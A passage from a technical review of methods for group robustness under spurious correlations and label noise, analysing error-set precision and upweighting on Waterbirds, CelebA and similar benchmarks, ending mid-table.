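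### Training sets with no minority examples

In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so π is zero. The test set still has all four groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% for standard training on this dataset. It lists Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure among the methods that need minority examples in the training set, and gives no Waterbirds-100 result for either.

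Part of the result can be worked out without running the experiments. Surner and colleagues also test the reverse task, in which the background is the label and the bird is the shortcut. Since every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land, the two tasks have the same training labels. A method that uses only the images and labels therefore gets the same information for both, as with the two versions of the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues built. At test time, a two-way classifier that sees a gull in a forest can be right about the bird or the background, but not both. Its worst-group accuracies on the two tasks can't add up to more than 100%, apart from differences between runs and in tuning.

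This limit holds for Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure too, and going beyond it requires information about which feature matters.

| Method | Extra input | Worst-group accuracy, label is the bird | Worst-group accuracy, label is the background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 37.9% | 62.7% | 100.6% |
| EPG (three versions) | boxes around the part of the image to use | 41.0–56.1% | 56.5–63.9% | 103.8–112.6% |
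| GALS | guidance from language about where to look | 56.7% | 72.9% | 129.6% |
| Invariance pairs | 124 pairs of images | 86.3% | 86.7% | 173.0% |

Surner and colleagues took the figures for EPG and GALS from earlier publications rather than running the methods themselves. The figures for standard training add up to almost exactly 100%, and those for every method with extra input add up to more.

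The row for standard training also shows what happens to r as π approaches zero. A model trained without any minority images still classifies about 38% of the worst group correctly, so it learns something about the birds even though the background would be enough. Its error rate on that group is 62%, well below the 90% assumed in the earlier tables. (This again applies to new images.)

The last method in the table uses invariance pairs. Each pair shows the same bird twice, once on its usual background and once pasted onto the other. Training alternates between two updates:

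1. The first update uses the pairs. For each image, the method multiplies every feature by the last-layer weights that connect it to the classes, which gives a matrix R of the feature's contributions to each class. The loss is the average distance ‖R − R′‖ between the two images of a pair, plus a penalty when images from different classes have matrices that are too similar. Without the penalty, the network could reduce the distance by giving every image the same features.
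2. The second update uses the ordinary loss on the training images. Before it, the method checks in what fraction of the pairs the model's two predictions differ. If the fraction is above a threshold, it shortens the ordinary gradient to a set fraction of the first update's gradient. If it is below, the ordinary gradient can be up to twice as long.

The best settings for Waterbirds-100 were strict, with a threshold of 10% and an ordinary gradient shortened to a tenth of the other one.

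Worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and only 87.0% with 1,208. But half of the images in these pairs are waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, which the training set lacks. Using 124 pairs means adding 124 minority images, equal to 2.6% of the training set, and giving the model the image that each one matches. Making the pairs also requires knowing that the background is the shortcut. The pairs therefore replace detection, and the 30-point gap to GALS reflects better information as well as the training method.

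Pasting birds onto backgrounds is also unusually easy. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the person's gender while keeping the hair colour and identity. The edits introduced artefacts, and gender and hairstyle are hard to separate. Worst-group accuracy averaged 74.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, compared with 47.8% for standard training. The published figure for Just Train Twice is 81.1%, but its training data included real photographs of blond men, and it was tuned using group labels.

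## Experiments that add wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Large datasets contain labelling errors, and the mislabelled examples end up in the error set too. To measure the effect, researchers take a standard dataset and change some of its training labels at random. The fraction of training examples with a wrong label is the label noise rate, η.

### Why wrong labels look like minority examples

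In this example, the task has two classes and the identification model uses only the background. Whether an image belongs to the minority depends on its true label, so a gull in a forest is a minority example even if its recorded label is landbird.

| Image | Recorded label | Prediction | In the error set? | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull at sea | waterbird (right) | waterbird | no | (1 − π)(1 − η) |
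| Gull at sea | landbird (wrong) | waterbird | yes | (1 − π)η |
| Gull in a forest | waterbird (right) | landbird | yes | π(1 − η) |
| Gull in a forest | landbird (wrong) | landbird | no | πη |

The error set contains the correctly labelled gulls in forests and the wrongly labelled gulls at sea. In both, the recorded label contradicts the background, which is all the model looks at. A wrongly labelled gull in a forest agrees with the background, so the error set misses it. The useful part of the error set is the correctly labelled minority, and its precision is

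precision = π(1 − η) / (π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η)

This is the noise-free formula with r = 1 − η and f = η, so even a model that follows the shortcut perfectly has a false-flag rate of at least η. Precision is one half when the noise rate equals the minority share.

| Minority share | 1% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 8% | 2% |
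| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

A real identification model also makes other mistakes. The rebuilt Waterbirds error set contained 49% of the minority images and 3.1% of the majority images, so its precision was 46%. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the model otherwise behaved the same, correctly labelled minority images would make up about 15% of the error set.

Estimates of the noise rate in real datasets vary widely. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, a 2023 paper on removing shortcuts, gives 1% as the usual order of magnitude. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, cite a study that found up to 40% in images labelled by people. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that Waterbirds contains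 some mislabelled birds. Even at the low estimate of 1%, a minority share of 0.5% limits precision to 33%.

Only the bird distinguishes the two kinds of mistake, because it matches the label of a correctly labelled gull in a forest but not the label of a mislabelled gull at sea. A model that recognises gulls classifies the gull in the forest correctly, so its error set contains the wrong labels but no minority examples. A model that can't recognise gulls puts both in its error set and can't distinguish them.

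George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, relate the same problem to how many similar examples the data contains. If one of a thousand similar images of gulls at sea is labelled "landbird", the label is clearly wrong. But where there are only a few images and their labels conflict, we can't tell from the data alone whether an odd one is a mistake or a rare but useful example. They give underrepresented groups as an example. This overlap between rare and mislabelled examples is also why Jung and colleagues could use self-influence, a score for finding wrong labels, to look for minority images.

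Comparing two models helps somewhat. The weight in Learning from Failure, CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D), is about 0.5 when both networks give a wrong label very low probability, and close to 1 for a minority image that the second network has learned. With 5% minority and 10% wrong labels, correctly labelled minority images would then have at most 49% of the combined weight of the two kinds, compared with 32% of the error set. But the second network would have to learn the minority images first, and early in training it gives the labels of both kinds low probability.

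### Reversed predictions

Oh and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
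| CelebA | Standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |

Standard training hardly suffers, so the damage comes from giving extra weight to the wrong labels. (At 20% noise on CelebA, Just Train Twice's results have a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have failed and others not.)

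On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice has an average accuracy of 13.5% at 20% label noise and 10.7% at 30%. Random guessing would score about 50% on this two-class task, so the second model must have learned to predict nearly the opposite of the correct labels.

The upweighting factor λ can explain this. Suppose 20 of every 100 gulls at sea carry the label "landbird" and all of them are in the error set. With λ = 100 they count as 2,000 images, while the 80 correctly labelled ones count as 80. The second model sees 25 times as much evidence that a gull at sea is a landbird as that it is a waterbird. In general the wrong label outweighs the right one on majority images when

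λ > (1 − η)/η

which is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. The minority share doesn't appear in this condition. On minority images the right label still wins, because there the error set contains the correctly labelled ones. The second model then classifies the minority well and the majority badly. Oh and colleagues saw this pattern in an invented two-dimensional dataset with 20% random labels, where Just Train Twice drew its boundary in favour of the minority and ignored the majority.

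Oh and colleagues say they followed the original setup for Just Train Twice, which used λ = 100 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. By the calculation above, the reversal should be complete at 10% noise, but Waterbirds accuracy is only partly reduced at that level. Perhaps the first model had fitted some of the wrong labels by the time its training stopped, which would have kept those examples out of the error set.

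They also tested laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which contain natural errors. Just Train Twice doesn't apply to predicting numbers, so they upweighted the examples with the highest loss instead. On one of the two datasets, this raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 with standard training to 1.20.

### Ten classes and a complete correlation

Wrong labels do less damage when there are more classes. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added label noise to the coloured digits and the damaged object pictures, which have ten classes each. They drew each new label from all ten classes, including the true one, so "10% noise" makes 9% of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

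| Dataset | Minority share | Added noise | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 63.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 77.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.9% | 29.7% | 24.5% |

Just Train Twice gains 24 points over standard training on the digits at a 1% minority share. In that test, correctly labelled minority examples would make up only about 9% of the error set of a model that uses only colour. But the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. Each wrong class gets 1% of the labels and the true class gets 91%, so λ would have to exceed 91 before any wrong class outweighed the true one. With 50% noise, λ would have to exceed only 11. Ahn and Yun tried values of λ from 1 to 100 and chose among them by accuracy on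 a validation set that was itself biased and noisy.

On the object pictures, Just Train Twice does no better than standard training in the first test and clearly worse in the second. It also gains little on these pictures without added noise, so the results don't show how much of the failure is due to wrong labels.

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tests the extreme case, in which there is no minority group. Every digit in a class has the same colour, and 1% of the images receive a random label. Every image whose label contradicts its colour is therefore a labelling error, and any detector of minority examples has zero precision. Learning from Failure was the only method in the comparison that failed. Its accuracy collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered, even though the test images had the same colours as the training images and a model that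 used colour alone would have done well.

### Noise-robust losses and SELF

Training the identification model with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels doesn't work, because the better the loss resists wrong labels, the more of them the error set contains. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. A model trained with such a loss ignores the label "landbird" on a gull at sea and still predicts "waterbird". This correct prediction differs from the recorded label, so the image enters the error set.

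(Generalised cross entropy, the loss of the first network in Learning from Failure, is one of these.)

Stromberg and colleagues tested a robust loss with RAD, a method that retrains only the last layer of a trained network. RAD first trains a last layer with a strong penalty on its weights, so that the layer relies on few features. It then trains another last layer, giving more weight to the examples the first one misclassified. With the robust loss, the error set still contained the minority at every noise level, but it also contained more mislabelled majority images as noise increased. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% at 10% noise, 58.1% at 15% and 46.5% at 20%. The ordinary loss did worse on CelebA, with 0% at 20% noise, but far better on two-class coloured digits, with 89.5% against 47.2% for the robust loss.

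SELF, a method by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, also retrains the last layer, but it keeps only the mistakes with the highest loss and then balances the classes. This makes it more vulnerable to wrong labels, because a confident model has its highest losses on them. If the model gives a gull at sea a probability of 0.999 for "waterbird" and the recorded label is "landbird", the loss is 6.9. If it gives a correctly labelled gull in a forest a probability of 0.1 for "waterbird", the loss is 2.3, so the mislabelled gull ranks higher.

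| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

For both methods, Stromberg and colleagues retrained on validation images, and in the Waterbirds validation set half of each class has the "wrong" background. With 10% label noise, 90% of the images misclassified by a model that uses only the background would still come from the minority groups. SELF still fell from 92.8% to 7.6%, even though the minority wasn't rare.

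*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defends selecting examples by loss, arguing that minority examples have a high loss throughout training, while mislabelled examples have erratic losses that rarely stay among the highest. In its experiment on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% wrong labels added, upweighting high-loss examples beat upweighting random ones. The experiment had no minority group and compared final performance, so it doesn't show which examples the method selected. A typical image of a gull at sea with the wrong label should also have a high loss in every epoch until the network memorises it, just as a minority image does.

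### Selecting by entropy

Oh and colleagues and Ahn and Yun both replace mistakes with entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, H is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 0.69 for an even split. The recorded label doesn't appear in the formula, so a gull at sea has the same entropy whether its label is right or wrong.

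The method of Oh and colleagues, END, works as follows:

1. Train an identification model with the loss 2 − 2p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. This loss cannot exceed 2, which limits the pull of wrong labels. A penalty discourages overconfident predictions, and the final prediction is an average over several snapshots of the weights.
2. Compute the entropy of each training image, fit a gamma distribution to the values and select the images in its upper tail.
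3. Add several copies of the selected images to the training set and train a second model in the ordinary way.

On Waterbirds, END's worst-group accuracy was 82.8% without added noise and 81.8% with 30% noise. On CelebA, it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. But without added noise on Waterbirds, END was less accurate than Just Train Twice, which reached 84.6%, and SSA, which also learns from a small set of group labels and reached 88.7%.

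On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the images that END selected were from the minority, and the rest were from the majority. END selects by entropy, which ignores labels, so about a third of those minority images would have wrong labels. Correctly labelled minority images would then make up roughly 21% of the selection, compared with 11% of the error set of a model that used only the background.

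Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, pushes its first model further towards the shortcut. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses at the start of each epoch and continues training only on the images that probably belong to the low-loss curve. These are mostly correctly labelled majority images. It then draws training images for the final model with probability proportional to their entropy, and trains that model with generalised cross entropy to limit the effect of the remaining wrong labels. On the digits, DENEB reached 91.8% with 1% minority images and 10% label noise, and 94.6% with 5% minority images and 50% label noise. Training with the same loss but without entropy sampling reached 19.5% and 73.5%. On the object pictures with 1% minority images, DENEB reached 26.1% and standard training 25.4%, a difference within run-to-run variation.

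Entropy can identify a gull in a forest only if the model is uncertain about it. A model that gives "landbird" a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61. A model that relies only on the background might give it 0.99, for an entropy of 0.06, about the same as for a typical gull at sea. The identification model must therefore have learned something about birds, but not enough to be confident. Oh and colleagues recognise this risk and penalise confidence to reduce it.

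This could become a serious weakness as the minority shrinks. The biased networks in the previous section misclassified 62% of new minority digits when the minority's share was 5%, and 91% when it was 0.5%. If the networks' confidence rises along with their error rate, the entropy of their predictions on minority examples falls, even as misclassification identifies more of those examples. None of these tests measured whether this happens. The smallest minorities tested were 1% of the digits and, in CelebA, the blond men, at 0.9%.

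A theorem by Oh and colleagues supports selecting examples by entropy, but it doesn't extend to nearly complete correlations. It concerns linear regression on many binary features, each somewhat informative about the label. Nearly all of the most uncertain examples have features that point away from their true class, and the fraction with wrong labels is at most η. Among high-loss examples, that fraction is above η. The proof requires every feature to occur in each class with a probability between ε and 1 − ε, for a fixed ε > 0. A feature that is always present in one class and never in the other violates this condition.

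### Correcting labels from nearest neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues tried to repair the labels before looking for misclassified examples. For each image, they used the base network's features to find the k most similar images, then replaced the image's label with the majority label among them. If errors are random, about 1 − η of the neighbours have the right label, so a larger k is better when there is more noise. One round of voting corrected most of the added errors in CelebA and Waterbirds. They then ran RAD on the repaired labels (kNN-RAD).

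Their experiments used a base network trained on clean labels. Jo and colleagues repeated the test with label noise at every stage, including the base network's training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Base network's training labels | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Clean (Stromberg and colleagues) | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | Noisy (Jo and colleagues) | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
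| CelebA | Clean (Stromberg and colleagues) | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | Noisy (Jo and colleagues) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |

On Waterbirds at 30% noise, 18 points of kNN-RAD's score come from using a clean base network. Stromberg and colleagues state that they assume such a network, and they argue from earlier work that features tend to remain useful despite label noise. Jo and colleagues' results only partly support that argument.

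A small minority would make the vote less reliable. If the network relies on the background, a gull in a forest may lie closest to woodland birds. The vote then changes the gull's correct label to "landbird", which agrees with the background, so the image drops out of the error set. Other gulls in forests can prevent this only if there are enough of them. Keeping the label takes at least six votes for "waterbird" with k = 11, and at least sixteen with k = 31, the largest value tried on Waterbirds. (An image probably counts as one of its own neighbours in this procedure.) At a minority share of 0.1%, a training set the size of Waterbirds has about five minority images, so they would lose the vote at k = 11 even if they were all next to each other.

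If the network groups images by bird, the gull's neighbours are gulls at sea, and the vote should keep its label. Stromberg and colleagues find that classes form tight clusters in CelebA and Waterbirds. In the two-class digits, each class forms several clusters, some possibly closer to the other class, and they had to use a smaller k. Half of their retraining data for Waterbirds comes from minority groups, so the experiment doesn't test the vote on a rare group.

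Jo and colleagues also added wrong labels only to the minority groups. With 10% noise in these groups, kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% noise, it fell to 7.5% and 63.7%. This drop is expected, because most minority images then have the wrong label and outvote the correctly labeled ones.

This kind of noise hides minority images from the error set because the wrong labels agree with the background. With 60% noise, a model that uses the background can't distinguish 144 of the 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set from ordinary majority images, so recall cannot exceed 40%. Unlike random noise, it doesn't add false positives to the error set.

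### Removing suspicious examples

Dropping suspected errors is simpler than correcting them. Ahn and Yun ran several published noise-removal methods on coloured digits with about 5,000 wrong labels. Most removed nearly all the wrong labels, but they also removed the minority images, because they treat any example that is hard to learn as an error. When Ahn and Yun gave the minority images 50 times the normal weight during training, the methods kept them and still removed the wrong labels. This weighting requires already knowing which images are in the minority, but the result is why DENEB deals with wrong labels last.

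*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* makes a narrower cut, removing only outliers from the error set of Just Train Twice. It takes the network's last-layer features x and computes the Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ of the example's class, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that class:

M(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The method measures distance in units of the class's own spread, drops misclassified examples that lie too far out, and upweights the rest. The two datasets are MultiNLI and FEVER. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The shortcut is again a negation word.

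On MultiNLI, dropping 1,821 outliers raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, dropping 2,077 left it nearly unchanged (50.5% and 50.2%) and raised average accuracy by 0.6 points. The researchers also read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset by hand. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers and 1 of the other examples had wrong labels. In MultiNLI, 10 of the outliers and 4 of the other examples did.

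So most of the outliers had correct labels, and some may have been minority examples. Nearly all the outliers came from one class in each dataset, "supports" in FEVER and "entailment" in MultiNLI. FEVER's worst group, supported claims with a negation word, belongs to the affected class, and its accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy did improve for MultiNLI's worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, which lost almost no examples to the filter. This difference would be expected if the filter also removes minority examples, but two datasets can't establish that as the reason.

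A rare group whose features differ from the rest of its class will also look like outliers under this distance, because the mean and covariance come from the whole class and the majority mostly determines both. The fewer members the group has, the less it shifts the mean towards itself.

The same conflict arises with poisoned data, which an attacker adds to the training set to control the model's behaviour. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya, 2025) found that methods that amplify suspected minority examples also amplify the poison. In one case the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspected poison also removed minority examples, and group robustness fell from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method didn't resolve the conflict. The paper also proves, under some assumptions, that a standard heuristic for finding minority examples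 cannot distinguish them from poison.

### Using a small set of trusted examples

Two recent methods are more robust to wrong labels. Both use a small trusted set of examples with reliable labels and known groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each training example by its estimated effect on the model's performance on this set. With up to 40% of the labels outside the trusted set flipped, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all mislabelled minority examples received a weight near zero, while most correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority examples.

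Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares each training image with trusted validation images from the minority groups of its recorded class. It uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one collection of points into another while moving them the least total distance, measured here between image features. Each training image gets a score f, which is higher if giving the image more weight would increase that total distance. Its weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ sets how sharply the weights differ. A woodland finch mislabelled "waterbird" has the same background as the trusted gulls in forests, but it gets a low weight if the features also represent the bird.

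Without added noise, the average weights on Waterbirds are 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land, 1.87 for waterbirds on water and 0.31 for landbirds on land. Multiplying these by the group sizes gives the 240 minority images 36% of the total weight. POTER reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 85.3% with 30% random noise and 78.3% with 60% noise in the minority groups.

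Label noise can hurt a method that knows the groups if it still relies on the loss. Group DRO uses the group of every training image and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. In Jo and colleagues' test on Waterbirds, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% at 30% noise.

In both of the newer methods, the trusted examples show what the minority groups look like when correctly labelled, which the misclassified examples cannot. Someone therefore has to find correctly labelled minority examples first. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when the validation set contains none from one of the groups, which becomes more likely as the correlation nears completeness.

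## Retraining experiments that test how much detection errors matter

An identification model's detection errors matter only through their effect on the second model. Precision limits how much upweighting can help a group, whatever the value of λ. Retraining experiments show how much accuracy depends on that limit.

### The limit on upweighting

Take a group that makes up a share π of the training set and has recall r, and let s be the error set's share of the training set. Every example starts with a weight of 1, and upweighting raises the weight of error-set examples to λ. The average weight becomes 1 + (λ − 1)r in the group and 1 + (λ − 1)s in the whole training set. The group's share of the total weight is therefore

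π(1 + (λ − 1)r) / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

If the group is enriched (r > s), this share rises with λ toward an upper limit of πr/s, the group's precision.

On Waterbirds, the error set contains about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. With λ = 100, this group's weight is 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 out of 30,238, or 16.2%. Raising λ to 1,000 would only increase it to 18.7%, because it cannot exceed the group's 19.1% share of the error set. The table gives the same calculation for all four datasets, using the λ that Liu and colleagues chose for each, along with their accuracies.

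| Dataset | λ | Worst group's share of the training set | Its share of the weight | Limit | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 1.2% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 50 | 0.9% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 6 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 57.4% | 69.3% |

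On MultiNLI, upweighting the error set raises the worst group's share of the total training weight by less than one percentage point, yet the group's accuracy rises by almost five points. One possible reason is that upweighting also changes the relative weights of pairs that contain a negation word, which the group's share of the total does not capture. The error set contains most of the neutral pairs with a negation word but few of the contradictions with one. After upweighting, the average neutral pair with a negation word counts 3.4 times as much as the average contradiction with one, so a negation word is weaker evidence of a contradiction than before.

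### Altering the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues also changed the Waterbirds error set by hand and retrained the second model. Removing all the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random image from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%. At least on this dataset, the number of images from each group seems to matter much more than which images they are.

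The removal lowered accuracy, even though it roughly doubled the error set's precision for waterbirds on land, from 19% to 40%, and raised that group's share of the weight from 16% to 29%. This result counts against judging an error set by its precision.

Of two further experiments, one replaced the minority images in the error set with random minority images, which are mostly landbirds on water. The other replaced the majority images with random majority images, which are mostly landbirds on land. The table shows what the second model would be trained on in each case, calculated from the rebuilt error set with λ = 100.

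| Error set | Waterbirds on land, share of weight | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land | Waterbirds, share of weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 1% | 85% | 2% | 23% | 72.6% |
| Unchanged | 16% | 68% | 56% | 64% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds on water removed | 29% | 13% | 56% | 36% | 80.7% |
| Minority images replaced at random | 9% | 62% | 41% | 57% | slightly lower than unchanged |
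| Majority images replaced at random | 16% | 38% | 26% | 30% | clearly lower than unchanged |

The background helps predict the label when the third and fourth columns differ. They are 83 points apart in the original training data but only 12 points apart after upweighting the full error set, even though most of that set is majority images. Upweighting an impure error set can therefore remove most of the shortcut's usefulness.

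Removing the waterbirds on water reverses the shortcut, so a water background now mostly indicates a landbird. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the rarity of waterbirds, but the two classes are about as unequal as before, though landbirds are now the larger class. The reversed shortcut looks like the better explanation here.

The last row supports their explanation better. The gap between the two backgrounds stays at 12 points, and waterbirds on land keep their 16% of the weight. The main change is that waterbirds as a whole drop from 64% of the weight to 30%, and worst-group accuracy falls clearly. So some false positives seem to help by giving the rare class more weight.

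(These weights are a reconstruction. Liu and colleagues also caution that they had tuned λ and the other settings for the full error set, which may account for part of the drops in accuracy.)

Upweighting a perfectly detected minority can do worse than upweighting an impure set. When Liu and colleagues used the group labels to upweight the true minority, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, upweighting the minority by a factor of 19 would make the background useless for predicting the label but would leave waterbirds with 23% of the total weight. On CelebA, their minority consists almost entirely of non-blond women, so upweighting it makes blond people an even smaller share of the weighted data. Perfect detection therefore helps little if the method upweights a large minority group and a tiny one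 by the same factor.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) tests a method that retrains only the last layer on a small balanced dataset. In every case tested, balancing this dataset by class gave much lower worst-group accuracy than balancing it by group.

### Better groups with the same second stage

Han and Zou held the second stage fixed and compared three ways of finding groups: an ordinary model's mistakes, the environment inference of EIIL, and their own method, GIC, which uses a labelled comparison dataset. They repeated the comparison with upweighting, Group DRO, subsampling and mixup as the second stage. Subsampling keeps all of the smallest inferred group and an equal number of images from each of the others. Mixup trains on blends of two images, for example two with the same label but different shortcuts.

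The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Second stage | Ordinary model's mistakes | EIIL | GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Upweighting | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | Subsampling | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| CelebA | Mixup | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds | Upweighting | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds | Subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
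| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Waterbirds | Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% |

GIC gives the best result in every row, so better groups generally lead to better models. The gains are largest on CelebA. On Waterbirds with upweighting, GIC's advantage is only 0.3 points, and both EIIL's groups and a version of GIC that uses unlabelled comparison data (82.1%) do worse than misclassified examples alone.

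The experiment can't separate the effects of recall and precision, because GIC usually improves both. But it shows that other choices matter about as much as the choice of groups. With groups from an ordinary model's mistakes, Waterbirds accuracy ranges from 75.6% to 83.8% depending on the second stage. Early stopping using a validation set with group labels added 2.0 to 6.4 points to GIC's results, which is similar to GIC's advantage over using an ordinary model's mistakes. That gain isn't available without group labels, however good the detector is.

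Group DRO with true groups reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, 9.7 and 5.1 points more than with GIC's groups. With mixup, the gap was 2.9 points on Waterbirds and zero on CelebA.

Han and Zou suggest that some detection errors may help mixup. GIC places some short-haired blond women among the blond men, which is a problem for upweighting and subsampling because it adds blond women to the group meant to balance them. But when mixup blends a blond woman with a long-haired blond man, the result still looks typically female. Blending her with a short-haired woman can produce an image that looks more like a blond man, which better breaks the link between long hair and blondness. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Mixup did only 0.1 points better with GIC's groups than with the true ones on CelebA, and it did worse on Waterbirds.

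### Whether recall matters more than precision

Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, because upweighting a majority image that the model already classifies correctly does little harm. The evidence is the single Waterbirds run with the blurring detector, in which Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were sampled equally often. Accuracy on the majority groups fell by at most 1.9 points.

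That the majority lost little doesn't mean that the false positives were free. They take up places that minority images would otherwise fill. Kumar's results for the two minority groups, which have almost the same recall, allow a rough test:

| | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| Minority images among the flagged images of the class | about 51% | about 34% |
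| Share of the sampling | about 13% | about 9% |
| Accuracy, standard training | 57.3% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy, detected groups | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, true groups | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| Part of the possible gain achieved | 82% | 27% |

At equal recall, the group with higher precision achieved three times as much of the possible gain. The groups also differ in size and in the model's initial accuracy, so precision may not fully explain the difference. But the comparison does not support the claim that precision matters less than recall.

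Jung and colleagues, by contrast, warn that upweighting wrongly selected majority examples can strengthen the shortcut. The formula for the group's weight implies that this can happen only if the error set contains a smaller share of minority examples than the training data does. If the share is larger, upweighting gives the minority more weight than standard training does, however impure the error set. None of the detectors above produces an error set with a smaller share for the Waterbirds minority as a whole or for the coloured digits.

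The warning makes more sense for a model that another method has already partly corrected. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned such models on their selected subset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a model trained with Lee and colleagues' feature-augmentation method raised accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% at a 5% minority share. At a 0.5% share, more than half of the subset came from the majority, and accuracy fell from 27.1% to 25.7%. That drop is within the variation between runs, and three other kinds of starting model improved at the same share.

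They also varied the number of images selected per class. Selecting more images lowered accuracy slightly at a minority share of 0.5% and raised it at 5%. At 0.5%, the usual selection of 100 images per class is already far larger than the number of minority images, so enlarging it adds almost only majority images. At 5%, the usual selection leaves out more than half of the minority images.

The next table compares their fine-tuned models on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with standard training and with Group DRO using the true groups. Precision and recall are for the selected subset.

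| Minority share | Precision | Recall | Standard training | Fine-tuned on the subset | Group DRO, true groups | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
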